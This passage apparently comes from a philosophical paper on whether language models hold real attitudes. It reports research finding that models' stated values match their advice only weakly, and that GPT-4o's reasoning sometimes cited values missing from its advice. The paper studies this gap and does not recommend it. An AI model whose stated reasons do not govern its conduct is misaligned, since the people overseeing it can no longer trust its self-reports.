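| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

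All four models did better than chance, so their advice had some connection with their stated values, but it was weak, and reasoning first made it weaker in three of the four. GPT-4o's reasoning often included values such as power and achievement that were missing from its advice.

The models' stated values were much steadier. When the researchers reworded the question about values for a smaller version of GPT-4o, its answers were about 92 percent consistent. So a model can describe its values nearly the same way each time and still give advice that doesn't reflect them. Someone who tested only its statements would think its values were more settled than they are.

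The scores may exaggerate the gap. If the model tells the nurse to check her savings first, the judging models may find nothing about benevolence in the advice and count it as neutral. The advice isn't unkind, but it would then seem not to match the model's earlier statement that benevolence should be encouraged. The judging models' ratings also agreed only moderately well with those of human judges. People are often inconsistent in the same way, so we would need to know how well Ana's advice to her friends matched the values she would tick on a form.

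This evidence bears on functional attitudes, not on emotional text or feeling. It is especially relevant to Gibbard's idea that someone who accepts a norm both avows it in discussion and lets it guide her. Language models are good at the discussion, but Rakshit and colleagues' attempts to repair the mismatch suggest that the guidance is weaker. When they had other models correct either the reasoning before the advice or the finished advice, correcting the finished advice worked better. If the stated reasons had controlled the advice, correcting the reasons should have been enough.

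Ben also condemns stealing and takes pens, but we don't conclude that he lacks an attitude against stealing. He hides the pens, makes excuses, and might stop if Ana embarrassed him. These reactions suggest that he accepts the norm but is failing to live up to it. Researchers could look for something similar in a model by pointing out a mismatch between its values and its conduct, then checking whether it acts differently in later tasks where nobody mentions the subject. An apology would be weak evidence, because models have also learned to apologize from human writing.
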